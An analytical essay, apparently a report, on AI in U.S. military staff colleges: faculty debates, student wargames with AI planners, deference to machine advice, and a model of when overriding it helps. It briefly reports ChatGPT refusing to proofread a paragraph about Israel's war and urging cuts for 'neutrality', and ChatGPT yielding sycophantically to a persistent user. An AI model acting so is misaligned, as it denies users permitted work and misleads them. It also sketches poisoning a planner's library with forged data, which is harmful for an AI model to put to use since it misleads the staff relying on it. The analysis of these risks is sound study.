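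Lacey supports his last premise, that AI improves critical thinking, mostly with comments from students, six of which he prints. One student calls AI a "Socratic sparring partner", another says it saves time for deeper thought, and Lacey's favourite comment describes it as a "strategic amplifier and cognitive multiplier". The students were writing to a teacher who had already published his enthusiasm for AI, and he offers no comparison with a class that worked without it. How the students use AI is better evidence. Some of them check a professor's causal claims, which fits Lacey's definition of critical thinking as questioning assumptions, but turning a book into a podcast doesn't fit it. He doesn't say how much time they spend on each.

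Lacey cites the Alpha School in Austin, Texas, as outside support. He says its pupils spend two hours a day with an AI teaching platform, humans teach fewer than a fifth of the classes, and test scores put the school in the top 0.1 percent nationally. These results are self-reported by the school. Its pupils come from wealthy homes, and Lacey calls the scores astonishing "even after controlling for" this, but he describes no such control. He also cites a Harvard study in which physics students learned faster from an AI tutor than in class.

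Both examples concern material with right answers. They may be a good guide to teaching doctrine or orbital mechanics, but a staff choosing between a landing and a siege has no right answer to check against. Lacey also takes a grade school as his model, which is odd because he told Woessner that PME is not grade school. Woessner should still like one idea in Lacey's version for officers, in which AI would teach the basics for two hours each morning and students would have to show basic proficiency in each module before starting the next.

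### Mastery, skepticism and the Geneva Conventions

Woessner's central premise is that people can doubt AI usefully only if they already know the subject. He says that he and Lacey get good results because they bring decades of knowledge to it. Lacey's habits support this, since he treats AI tools as very clever research assistants whose work he always has to check. The obvious objection is that students could acquire that knowledge with AI's help. Woessner replies partly that students who expect to be tested without AI will do the reading, while those who don't may let a machine do it. But he never says how much mastery is enough. Because nobody finishes learning strategy the way a student can finish learning to calculate a regression, a strict rule of mastery first could postpone AI indefinitely.

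Woessner's main example of expert skepticism is a long argument he had with ChatGPT about the morality of dropping atomic bombs on Japan. ChatGPT told him that the Geneva Convention bound the United States to protect civilians whatever the other side did. Woessner asked whether this held even if the enemy ignored the convention and murdered millions, and ChatGPT said yes, which he found "jarring". He pointed to Article 2, which he took to mean that a state must accept and apply the convention to enjoy its protection, and to Article 4, under which nationals of a state "not bound by the Convention" are not protected. After much pressing, ChatGPT conceded that gross violations affect the parties' obligations. Woessner presents the episode as a warning, because a student would probably have accepted the first answer.

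The treaty mostly supports the first answer. The sentence he quotes is from Article 4 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which deals with civilians. In Article 1, which all four 1949 conventions share, states promise to respect them "in all circumstances". The condition in Article 2 applies to a state that has not joined. If such a state fights in a war, the members remain bound towards one another, and they are also bound towards the outsider if it accepts and applies the rules. Article 2 does not release members from their duties when another member breaks the rules. The limit in Article 4 also concerns states that are not bound, and a state that joins and then commits atrocities is still bound.

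The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promoted the conventions and publishes the standard commentary on them, explains Article 1 in the same way. Each state makes its promise unilaterally, and the promise does not lapse when an enemy breaks its own. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supports this reading, because it generally allows states to suspend a treaty after a serious breach but makes an exception for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties. The law on this point is about as settled as international law gets, although Woessner objected that ChatGPT had presented one school's opinion as settled law. He would have had a better case with mustard gas, another of his examples, because many states joined the separate 1925 treaty on gas warfare only on condition that they could retaliate in kind.

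Woessner criticizes a sound part of ChatGPT's answer but doesn't mention a serious mistake in it. The United States dropped the bombs in 1945, and the convention on civilians dates from 1949. The Geneva Conventions in force during the war protected wounded soldiers and prisoners, not civilians in a city under attack. Even the 1949 convention is mainly about civilians in enemy hands. Woessner says the question of reciprocity has "profound implications" for the legality of the bombings, but neither his critique nor ChatGPT's answer seems to address whether the treaty applied.

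So in this example Woessner, an experienced scholar of political bias in universities, overrode a largely correct answer outside his field. ChatGPT then backed down, but that does not show he was right, because chatbots tend to give way to persistent users, a fault known as sycophancy. Devine and Graham want schools to design their own tools to avoid it. Woessner's wider worry still stands, and is perhaps stronger than he intended, because if a dean can be misled about which treaty applies, so can a major. But general confidence in challenging AI would not have helped either of them, since they needed to look up the treaty and its date.

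Whenever students use AI in a debate, Woessner would have them ask what it left out, whether it was fair to both sides, and what moral assumptions it made. Teachers would praise those who found flaws. These are good questions, but students who earn praise only for finding fault may learn blanket skepticism and reject sound answers along with flawed ones. Teachers could avoid this by also praising a student who checks a suspicious answer and reports that it was right.

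### Hidden values, deference and sabotage

Woessner also argues that AI's balanced tone hides value judgments made by the people who build it. He got competing ethical views when he asked about the bombing of Japan, but a flat condemnation when he asked whether Russia could use atomic weapons on Ukraine. He agrees with the condemnation but attributes the change of tone to rules that programmers deliberately wrote.

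The contrast is weak evidence for that. Historians have argued about Hiroshima for eighty years, and very few Western writers defend a nuclear attack on Ukraine, so a model that reflects its training text might answer the two questions differently without any special rule. A stronger example came when he asked ChatGPT to proofread his article only for grammar and readability. It refused to edit a paragraph that mentioned Israel's war against Hamas. When he replaced this with the Second World War, it recommended leaving out the reference to war to "maintain neutrality".

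He suggests giving several AI systems the same moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley from one group of people towards another, and comparing their answers to reveal such influences. A staff college could do the same with planning by asking three AI planners to rank the same plans for the port. If one consistently put speed above avoiding civilian losses, students would see a preference that a single fluent briefing might conceal. Lacey dismisses warnings about programmers' influence as fit for schoolchildren, but officers who know that AI systems have built-in preferences may still not know which preferences a particular tool has.

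Woessner's most important premise is an observation from the Army War College, where students who readily questioned their classmates showed "a strange type of deference" to AI on controversial issues. Deference here means adopting a machine's view because the machine produced it, without checking it independently. He contrasts this with research on university politics, which finds that students often resist their professors' views, partly because they discount sources that seem biased. A chatbot that sounds neutral and well informed on every subject may not meet the same resistance.

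Woessner gives no numbers and calls the vulnerability "initial", so it may fade with experience. Lacey's students appear to behave differently, since they use AI to challenge their own professor. They may be thinking independently, or they may be deferring to the chatbot instead of the professor. To tell which, a teacher would need to know what they do when the professor is right and the chatbot is wrong.

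His last premise is that officers without independent judgment, the ability to form and defend a view without a machine's answer, could fall victim to systems that America's adversaries have sabotaged. He does not explain how, but an adversary could, for example, slip false documents into the library that an AI planner searches. If a forged survey listed a load limit for the port's pier that was higher than the true one, the planner would repeat the figure with a proper citation.

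The danger is real, but unaided study offers limited protection against it, because a competent saboteur would choose an error that a well-educated officer would find plausible. Secure libraries and a second, independent source for critical figures would offer more protection. The argument for practice without AI is stronger when a staff discovers the sabotage and has to switch the tool off. Devine and Graham make a similar argument about jamming, which could cut headquarters off from their AI tools when they most need them. In both cases, officers would have to finish the plan themselves.

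### Jensen's battle labs

Jensen would change the schools more than either of them. He wants smaller, more selective colleges where students spend most of their time designing and fighting campaigns, and where some students fail. He complains that commercial models give better answers about celebrities than about Clausewitz. Faculty would organise history, theory and doctrine into material for training models. The schools would also record students' estimates and plans and use the best ones to improve the military's models through reinforcement learning with human feedback. In this method, people judge or correct a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers of the kind those people prefer.

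The proposal depends on the students' work being good and their own. If they draft their plans with AI, the military would partly be training models on the output of other models. It is also hard to tell which plans are best, since most will never be tested in war. Jensen wants officers who can challenge what algorithms produce, so in principle he agrees with Woessner about the kind of graduate the schools need.

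Lacey supports most of this and thinks a working version of the database and model could be ready within months. But he asks when students would learn the foundations if they spent the whole year on narrow research. This is slightly unfair, because Jensen says students must demonstrate "foundational expertise". Still, Jensen doesn't say when anyone would teach it to them, and he wants less time for core courses. Lacey would find the time with his two-hour AI lessons, which would leave the rest of the day for history, wargames and research.

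War on the Rocks' *School of War or School of Battle?* makes a related objection to recent plans for more technical teaching. Unless students work longer hours, time spent on new technology must come from strategy or history. Its cautionary example is the military analyst Jan Bloch, who declared in 1901 that new weapons had made military history useless. He was right that firepower and trenches would make decisive battles impossible, but he also thought war had become too costly for rational states to fight. Lacey would say that AI removes this trade-off by teaching students the basics faster, but that depends on whether colonels would see results like Alpha's.

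Schools could also study AI without making it the purpose of the year. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, a commentary from the Army War College, recommends using wargames in military education to stress-test AI tools and tell companies what to fix. It examines Donovan, a system that struggles with calculation and reasoning about geography. A student staff that tried to make such a tool fail would learn its weaknesses during an ordinary planning exercise, so this need not take time away from foundations.

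### Incentives and workload

Devine and Graham think both professors miss the causes of the problem. They say Lacey passes too lightly over misconduct and Woessner treats AI mainly as a measurement problem. Their own explanation is that officers have too much to do and can finish assignments with almost no effort by handing them to AI. They also draw on *Lying to Ourselves*, a 2015 study by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, to argue that endless demands to certify compliance have dulled Army officers' sense of dishonesty, so a signed promise not to misuse AI would achieve little.

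They would reduce assigned reading, offer civilian instructors bonuses or time off for learning to use AI well, and reward students who show they can combine AI with their own judgment. They also suggest having students write essays in a school's own AI program, which would record how the text developed and offer advice.

The charge of neglecting incentives fits Lacey better than Woessner. Woessner says he wants "rational incentives" for students to master the material, and one of his first academic articles was about how university policies can encourage misconduct. But he does neglect workload. An officer who has several hundred pages to read on Thursday and a checkpoint on Friday has a strong incentive to study AI summaries for the test. Lacey asks for more reading, in whole books, although he covers fewer topics and supplies study guides. Devine and Graham would assign less reading. Their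 diagnosis rests largely on what one instructor and one recent graduate have seen, so it is uncertain how common the problem is. Still, a college could easily try lighter reading lists.

### Where Lacey and Woessner really disagree

Some of the dispute between Lacey and Woessner is about tone. Neither professor wants a general ban on AI, and both expect graduates to work with it for the rest of their careers. Both tell people to check its output and value having students defend their ideas aloud. Lacey insists that critical thinking needs a large store of knowledge, and Woessner could have made the same point.

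Under Lacey's rules, an officer could graduate without ever having written a serious argument alone. Woessner would require some unaided work, including handwritten exams, even if AI later did most of the officer's drafting. They disagree partly about what writing is for. Lacey treats it mainly as a way to produce documents, which machines now do quickly. For Woessner, it is one of the skills through which officers learn to reason for themselves, and a good document from a machine is no substitute for that.

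They also disagree about who should teach the basics and how much teachers should be able to restrict AI. Lacey would give most basic teaching to AI systems and expects that limiting students' use of AI will soon amount to "professional malpractice". Woessner would keep teachers in charge and let them have students close their laptops at set times. Marine Corps University's current policy is between these positions. It permits AI by default but lets a teacher restrict it for a stated reason.

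These choices depend on whether experienced officers defer to AI when it is wrong. If they seldom do, Woessner's checkpoints would be less urgent, though they could still be useful for practice without AI. If they often do, neither Lacey's four hours of instruction nor an officer's age is enough to prevent this. Both professors rely on what they have seen in their own classrooms, and neither reports planting an error to see who would catch it.

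## How student staffs deferred to AI planners, or ignored them

Several American staff and war colleges have let student staffs plan or wargame with AI since 2024, and instructors have published what they saw. Few of these instructors set out to test whether officers would resist bad advice, since most wanted to know whether the tools were useful. The evidence of deference is mostly incidental, such as a recorded remark or a result that a staff argued about.

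### What counts as deference

An officer defers to a machine when she adopts its recommendation because the machine made it, without checking it herself. To an observer, this looks the same as trust based on evidence. Suppose the AI planner for the port operation recommends landing on the eastern beach, and the operations officer writes that into the plan. She may have compared the advice with the tide tables, or she may know that the tool chose workable beaches in twenty earlier exercises. Either would justify her trust, and she would withdraw it if the tool began to choose beaches that flood.

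The officer may instead be accepting the AI's suggestion to save effort, as she would accept a tired captain's at two in the morning. In that case, more time or more staff would help her more than a lecture on AI. A division operations officer described this pressure to William Barry and Blair Wilcox of the Army War College, who report in a Modern War Institute article that staffs short of people or experience often find it easier "to edit than create". If the problem is anchoring, she could reject the eastern beach the AI suggested and still spend the night comparing beaches when the better plan was to advance by road.

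Deference is easiest to recognise when an officer accepts a recommendation despite already having evidence against it. Kahn and colleagues also describe the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives. Their example is the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

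A trial can isolate deference to AI only if it records what officers thought before they saw the AI's advice, whether the advice was right, and whether they would have taken it from a person. The West Point aircraft test did all three with individual cadets, but none of the student-staff trials described below did all three.

### "The machine said it was okay"

In the clearest case, a team on the Army War College's Theater Army Staff Course used Donovan, an AI planner sold by Scale AI, in a wargame about the Army's Pacific command on 18 July 2025. Donovan was running on a classified network and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. According to *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), instructors had at first discouraged the team from using AI because of what they had seen in an earlier game. The team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. Its plan looked valid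 but took no account of limited resources. The team realised this thirty minutes into play, but one member still sided with the tool, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

The parts of this episode need different explanations, though Wilcox and Metcalf treat all of it as anchoring and automation bias. When the team took up the plan, it may have been deferring, saving effort or making a reasonable bet, since nobody yet had evidence against it. The half hour spent on a plan that was flawed from the start looks more like anchoring. Only the remark fits deference closely, because by then the team knew about the flaw and the speaker's only reason was that the machine had approved. Even so, an officer who had just helped lead a team astray might say the same words as an excuse. The other players had found the problem,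 and thirty minutes isn't obviously slow, since Wilcox and Metcalf don't report how long a team without Donovan takes to notice a shortage in its own plan.

Withholding the tool at first evidently did not prevent the trouble. Wilcox and Metcalf don't mention whether the players had written down a plan of their own before using Donovan. If they hadn't, they had waited without forming a view to weigh against the tool's output.

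The instructors had reason to expect trouble with resources. In late May 2025 the college's Center for Strategic Leadership had used Donovan in a weeklong wargame, classified secret, described in Barry and Wilcox's issue paper *Centaur in Training*. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) explain what went wrong in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*. When asked for a movement time, Donovan guessed from its data instead of calculating. It also reasoned poorly about geography, which made movement tables even less reliable, and it could not recall earlier rounds unless users managed its memory. The programme that paid for the licences had no way to fund repairs, so Donovan did not improve. A plan that ignored resource limits seven weeks later is about what one would expect from such a system, though Wilcox and Metcalf don't attribute the July failure to these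 faults.

Wilcox wrote or co-wrote all these accounts, so they largely describe one group's experience with one product. He and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", which is fair. It shows that an officer on a planning course can defer in this way, but not how many do.

### Nine turns in under three hours

At the Command and General Staff College, students argued with the AI more. In a one-day wargame with 32 students on 12 November 2025, two staff groups fought a campaign in the Indo-Pacific with an AI agent as umpire. Students entered each unit's task and location in a spreadsheet, and the agent returned a report of 800 to 1,200 words on losses, positions, fuel and what each side had discovered about the other.

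The published results are mostly about pace. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026), by the instructors Williams and Joyce and four of the students, reports nine full turns in under three hours, while teams without AI managed one or two. DVIDS also reports nine turns but compares them with about two "per exercise day", which is a different measure. The participants also write that the two groups completed nine turns "in total". If the nine turns were split between the groups, each played four or five, and the gain over the better teams without AI was a little over twofold rather than the fivefold reported in both accounts.

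That would still be a lot of extra practice, but it isn't evidence of better decisions. The participants also count the hundreds of random simulations inside each turn, and so treat nine turns as the equivalent of 900. But a staff learns from a turn by deciding what to do in it, and the students decided nothing in the simulations. The participants write that students with AI identified 40 percent more risks and branches (alternative ways the campaign might develop), but they don't explain how they counted these or whether the additional risks were serious.

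The students' corrections to the agent's reports are more informative. They raised the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated missile salvoes, stopped it from moving supply units that had no orders to move, and corrected overly optimistic loss estimates. They had tables of hit probabilities to consult, and had practised overriding the agent during their two hours of instruction. So novices with a standard to check against did correct a machine, at least for the kind of error their teachers had warned them about.

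On the sixth turn, the agent reported a fuel shortage at a staging base that the students responsible for supply had missed. This may be AI at its most useful, since a tired staff easily loses track of consumption across several sea routes. But the agent may have miscalculated. The Small Wars Journal article presents the report as a pivotal moment but doesn't mention anyone checking the fuel calculation independently.

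The groups checked each report in huddles of 60 to 90 seconds, but reading one takes an officer three to five minutes at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute. Each turn lasted 15 to 25 minutes, so the students may have read the report before the huddle began. If they hadn't, they could discuss only what looked odd, which would not include a plausible error in a fuel table.

### Asking the same model twice

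In another wargame at the college with an AI agent as umpire, the staff doubted the agent at first and then changed its mind. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by the instructor Thad Weist and the students Skyler Kepley and Braxton Musgrove, describes the game, which this time used a model comparable to GPT-4.1. For the first course of action, the staff described every friendly move in detail, and the results kept favouring friendly forces. For the second, it ran two agents side by side and gave one of them only the main effort and key tasks. The staff found that agent's results far more realistic.

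The argument came on the third turn, when a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five defending companies. The agent left the friendly side with 75 percent of its strength and the enemy with 40 percent, which the staff thought too good to be true. When they asked for its reasoning, the agent attributed the result to the battalion's full access to close air support, attack helicopters and artillery. The staff reran the turn, and friendly strength fell to 65 percent with weaker artillery, 70 percent with weaker air support, and 55 percent with both. Weist and colleagues conclude that this "proved that the AI's initial logic was sound".

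The reruns show only that the model's answer moved in a sensible direction when its inputs changed. The four results would have come out in the same order even if the model had overstated friendly strength by twenty points every time. The differences are also small enough that they could be due to chance, since each version was run only once and a language model may answer the same request differently on another attempt. A model's explanation of its answer is itself generated text and may not describe how it arrived at the number.

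The staff noticed a suspicious result, asked for reasons and tried to test them. It learned that it had been discounting its own fire support, which was worth knowing whatever the true losses would have been. But everything that changed its mind came from the model it was checking. An officer could have checked the result independently by working out the turn by hand from the doctrinal tables in the agent's library. Weist and colleagues call the human "gut check" the final arbiter of realism, but in their main example the staff set its gut check aside.

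Other courses have used AI in roles where students could hardly reject its output. The Army War College's Pacific Strategy game, described in its online journal War Room, covers a Chinese invasion of Taiwan over three days. Students wrote their plans mostly by hand, and faculty then ran them through a language model, which compared the plans and recommended an outcome. In this first version, faculty let the model choose its criteria, which were the balance of risk and decisiveness, the combination of forces across domains, and dealings with allies. Instructors decided the large battles themselves and edited out hallucinations, but they used the model's estimates of losses, such as 70 percent of two Chinese amphibious brigades.

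When AI umpires a game, any deference to it would come from the teachers, since students have to accept the losses an umpire assigns in order to play. Small Wars Journal reports that AI stood in for the higher headquarters in a two-week exercise with 61 students at the Command and General Staff College. The same caution applies there, because a staff is supposed to obey its higher headquarters.

### Marine students who asked each other

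At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, faculty had more trouble getting students to keep using AI. The college held five planning exercises in 2024–25 and gave a small number of students a language-model tool in four of them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), by a faculty member and a graduate, draws on student surveys and the vendor's usage records. Students used the tool most in the early planning steps, especially mission analysis, and less in the later ones. Those who kept using it reported better answers, perhaps because their prompts improved with practice or because students who were getting poor answers had stopped.

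Many students began with enthusiasm and grew frustrated when they could not turn a prompt into anything useful. When a question came up, they tended to turn to one another instead to settle it, debate the options and improve the product. They had no evidence that the tool was more reliable than their classmates, so this wasn't algorithm aversion. It was often the reasonable choice, because a student can question a classmate about his answer, and the classmate will have to live with the plan.

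Chapa and Cantu see a missed opportunity. They want planning teams to reorganise around AI, with prepared prompts and set checkpoints at which a team must look at AI output. Woessner's checkpoints do the opposite and exclude AI, though teams could use both kinds. Chapa and Cantu sensibly ask officers to compare the AI's analysis with their own, which implies that officers have done some analysis themselves. But the case for making AI compulsory is weak, because the college judged success by whether students wrestled with the tool and learned from mistakes, and didn't try to find out whether teams that used AI more produced better plans.

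### Officers consult AI where they can least check it

The most troubling observation from the Marine exercises is that students seemed more willing to consult the AI tool when they were working outside their specialty. An Army artillery officer told Chapa and Cantu that he was much more eager to use it when an exercise made him a supply planner or an information planner. In the early exercises, small teams put many students into unfamiliar jobs. In the last and largest one, many worked in their own specialty, felt little need to consult the tool, and often found its answers redundant when they did. The novelty may also have worn off by then, so expertise may not explain the whole decline in use, but the artillery officer clearly linked his own eagerness to the job he was given.

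His reasoning was sensible but incomplete. The students knew that language models hallucinate, and they expected a model to be more reliable on the basics of another branch than on the finer points of their own. A beginner also gains more from a competent summary. But he is poorly equipped to notice when the summary is wrong, and might well accept a fuel figure for a different vehicle.

Invented numbers show how the two effects can work against each other. Suppose the tool gets 20 in 100 specialist answers wrong in an officer's own field, but only 10 in 100 basic answers wrong outside it. If he catches four out of five errors in his own field and one out of ten outside it, he misses 4 errors per 100 answers in his field and 9 per 100 outside it. None of these trials measured the real rates. An earlier War on the Rocks account of a student planning exercise with Scale AI called falsification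 a human responsibility, and the Marine results suggest that officers often take it on in subjects they don't know.

One purpose of a trial at Fort Leavenworth was to use AI to fill gaps in expertise. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), by Weist and Kepley, compares a staff of 14 students doing a mission analysis in the usual way with two students who built AI agents for the same task. One agent filled the role of intelligence specialist. The larger staff took about five hours and the pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents. Weist and Kepley rated the AI briefing 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent if they left out slides that depended on graphics. The intelligence part scored only 30 percent because the agent could describe terrain but could not draw a map of it.

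The saving in labour is large, roughly 70 officer-hours against four, but the rating is harder to interpret because it used the human briefing as the standard. An error in both briefings would count as a match, and an improvement on the human briefing could count as a difference. Weist and Kepley don't identify the raters or say whether they knew which briefing was which. They also don't report putting any deliberate errors in the scenario.

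The AI briefing also lacked some elements, such as risk assessments. Weist and Kepley blame gaps in the instructions they gave the agents. On a staff of 14, someone would probably have asked about risk. Weist and Kepley acknowledge that polished AI output can hide trade-offs that a human staff would bring out through friction and debate, and they answer that people must validate what the agents produce. But an AI intelligence agent is most attractive to a team that has no intelligence officer, and such a team has nobody well qualified to validate the agent's output. A large headquarters could send the output to a specialist in another section, but a team of two has to find one elsewhere or accept the risk.

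### Can a language model cope with the unprecedented?

Wilcox and Metcalf also argue that these models cannot do part of an officer's work. They say command decisions require abductive reasoning, which they define as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable". Generative AI, they argue, reasons only inductively, by predicting from what it has already seen, so it must fail when war produces something new. Barry and Wilcox had made the same claim for the Modern War Institute in May 2025. Philosophers usually use the term "abduction" for something more ordinary, inferring the explanation that best fits the evidence, as a doctor does from symptoms. The definition matters because a model might be able to make a diagnosis and still fail in a situation without precedent.

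Wilcox and Metcalf's evidence is an exercise on 1 July 2025, in which students on the basic course for Army strategists proposed American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan never raised it. At the end, the lead facilitator remarked that student proposals had neglected Taiwan since it dropped out of the news. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that Donovan could not reason well enough to introduce a factor nobody had given it, and that no amount of prompting would have changed this.

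Taiwan is a poor example of an unprecedented problem. A Chinese attack on the United States is one of the most discussed scenarios in modern strategy, and an enormous amount of writing links it to Taiwan, so Donovan's omission looks like a failure to bring up something relevant and familiar. Wilcox and Metcalf don't report what the students asked Donovan, or whether anyone tried a simple prompt such as "What have we left out?" The students also failed to bring up Taiwan, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot reason abductively. The facilitator did notice the omission, but seems to have done so by comparing this class with earlier ones, which is induction.

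The exercise also provides some evidence against deference. The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, though they overlooked an issue that was also missing from Donovan's output.

More recent results make the general claim harder to defend. In January 2026, Breaking Defense reported on an Air Force experiment that used a complex scenario involving several services, which Air Force training doesn't usually cover. The best of several AI tools produced courses of action faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. Picking the best tool after the event overstates how well AI tools do in general, and a scenario that is new to airmen may still resemble text the model was trained on. But the professionals did worse in an unfamiliar scenario, which is where Wilcox and Metcalf expect human judgment to be valuable.

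The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, now run by the ARC Prize Foundation, test more directly whether a system can solve unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o, the model behind Donovan, solved about 5 percent of them. In December 2024, months before Barry and Wilcox published their claim, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with far more computing power. The model had trained on published puzzles of the same kind, but not on the ones in the test. These results are evidence against the idea that such systems are inherently unable to handle new problems.

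Still, each puzzle has a right answer, and its examples contain everything needed to find it. A staff may have to notice that something is missing from what it has been told. High scores on these puzzles therefore don't show that a model would have thought of Taiwan, but they do make it unwise to build a course on the premise that novel problems will always require humans. The July exercise supports the more modest lesson that a staff shouldn't count on either its AI planner or its own members to mention what the scenario leaves out.

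The student trials with Donovan and the Leavenworth agents used models of the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 generation, which are now well behind the leading systems. Newer models may soon overcome the weakness at arithmetic and maps seen in those trials, but officers may still defer to AI planners as the planners improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer whose planner has been right all year has less reason to check its next movement table than one who has seen Donovan get a table wrong, and may be out of practice when the planner does err.

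*Agentic Warfare*, by Donovan's maker Scale AI, concedes that current pilots produce "too little comparative evidence" and asks the Pentagon to compare staffs with and without AI in every major wargame that uses it. Scale AI would profit from more such games, but the comparison is a good one. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) also describes an experiment, with no student staff, that aimed to gather empirical evidence on how humans and AI work together in wargames. Comparing staffs with and without AI could show whether the tools improve plans. To measure deference, the organisers would also have to give some staffs a bad recommendation without warning and see who objects.

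## When doubting a machine recommendation improves decisions

Woessner wants classroom practice to give officers a "reflexive skepticism" towards AI. Whether this improves their decisions depends on how much good advice they reject along with the bad, and on what they replace it with. Planting a bad recommendation and counting who objects would be an incomplete test, because a staff that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

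### Blanket skepticism and calibrated reliance

Blanket skepticism is doubt that lowers acceptance of sound and flawed recommendations alike. An operations officer who distrusts the AI planner on principle will reject its good plan to advance by road as readily as its plan to land on a beach that floods. Calibrated reliance means accepting sound recommendations and rejecting flawed ones. Nobody does this perfectly, so it is a matter of degree.

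Rejecting good advice is a common mistake. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during a quiz. In 46 of them the students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly, while in 13 they followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer. This doesn't prove the students were too suspicious, because a tool that is usually right gives people many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. Officers would face the same imbalance with any AI planning tool worth buying, since it would also usually be right.

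### When overriding pays

Four quantities are enough to work out the trade-off. Let p be the share of the planner's recommendations that are sound. When an officer rejects a recommendation, she replaces it with her own plan, which has a chance q of being sound. She rejects a share d of the flawed recommendations and a share f of the sound ones.

If she always accepts, a share p of her final plans are sound. Overriding gains a sound plan when she rejects a flawed recommendation and her replacement is sound, which happens in a share (1 − p)dq of all cases. It loses one when she rejects a sound recommendation and her replacement is flawed, which happens in a share pf(1 − q). Replacing a sound plan with another sound one, or a flawed plan with another flawed one, leaves the total unchanged. Her net gain over always accepting is therefore

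(1 − p)dq − pf(1 − q)

and overriding helps only when

d/f > p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q).

The ratio d/f measures how much more readily she rejects flawed advice than sound advice. If she is equally skeptical of all advice, d equals f and the gain shrinks to d(q − p). She then comes out ahead only if her own plans are sound more often than the planner's, and in that case she would do even better to switch the planner off.

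Suppose an officer's own plans are sound 60 percent of the time (q = 0.6) and the machine planner makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are sound. If she accepts them all, she ends up with 80 sound plans. If she rejects half at random and uses her own plans instead, she ends up with 70. If she rejects three quarters of the flawed ones (d = 0.75) but only one in eight of the sound ones (f = 0.125), she ends up with 85, because she repairs nine flawed plans and spoils four sound ones.

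If the planner improves until 95 of its 100 recommendations are sound, the same officer with the same skill gets 92.5 sound decisions, fewer than the 95 she would get by accepting every recommendation. She now has only five flawed recommendations to catch and 95 sound ones she might reject by mistake.

| Sound recommendations per 100 | Always accept | Reject half at random | Reject 75% of flawed, 12.5% of sound |
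|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 55 | 70 |
| 80 | 80 | 70 | 85 |
| 90 | 90 | 75 | 90 |
| 95 | 95 | 77.5 | 92.5 |

These figures are invented for illustration, but they still give colleges a reason for caution. When the planner is right nine times in ten, this officer's doubt neither improves nor worsens her plans on balance. A habit of doubt that helped her with one year's planner could make her plans worse with a more accurate planner the next year, unless she also got better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

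### Costlier errors and harder cases

The calculation treats all flawed plans as equally bad, but some do more harm than others. Suppose the planner's errors do twice as much harm as the officer's, perhaps because the planner sends tanks onto a pier that collapses, while her worst mistakes only land them a day late. If the planner is right 95 times in 100, always accepting its plans leaves five flawed plans and ten units of harm. The discriminating officer ends up with more flawed plans, 7.5 on average, but only 1.25 of them are the planner's, so her skepticism reduces the total harm to 8.75 units.

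High stakes alone do not have this effect. If a mistake about the pier would be equally disastrous whoever made it, higher stakes multiply both sides of the calculation equally and the break-even ratio does not change. High stakes do justify spending more time on checking, which may improve her ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones, or improve the plan she would use instead.

The calculation also assumes that her own plan is as likely to be sound when the planner is wrong as when it is right, but problems the planner gets wrong may be hard for her too. In the example where the planner is right 80 times in 100, suppose her own plans are sound 70 percent of the time where it succeeds and 20 percent where it fails. Her average is still 60 percent. She again rejects 15 of the 20 flawed recommendations and 10 of the 80 sound ones, but now she repairs three plans and spoils three,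 so her skill at spotting errors no longer raises the number of sound plans.

Bainbridge (1983) described a similar problem in automated industrial plants. When an operator has to take over from the automation, something has probably gone wrong with the process, and controlling it will require unusual actions. The operator therefore needs to be "more rather than less skilled" than average. An officer who takes over from an automated planner during an unexpected enemy move is in much the same position.

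Officers can often look something up, which is better than accepting the planner's answer or inventing their own. If a tide table settles which beach floods, the officer's replacement is almost certain to be right, so q approaches 1 and the break-even ratio falls towards zero. Suspicion then takes only the time needed to check the table. It has a greater downside in judgments such as whether the enemy would counterattack, where no table exists. A course that told officers to doubt all AI output equally would miss this difference.

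Most officers also won't know how often their planner is right. *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, attributes much neglect of useful automation to false alarms. These often arise because nobody considered how rare the condition to be detected is. A staff is likely to raise too many false alarms too if it looks for the planner's errors without knowing roughly how common they are. Testing the planner on past exercises would give at least an estimate of its error rate.

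### Training on a machine that fails

The best evidence that training can reduce errors of this kind comes from a Berlin laboratory experiment in which engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check each diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

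In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students who used an automated aid to diagnose faults. All of them first spent about four hours learning to diagnose seven faults without the aid, and had to pass a test. The researchers told everyone that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect and that they should always check it. The aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and gave all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the other 44.

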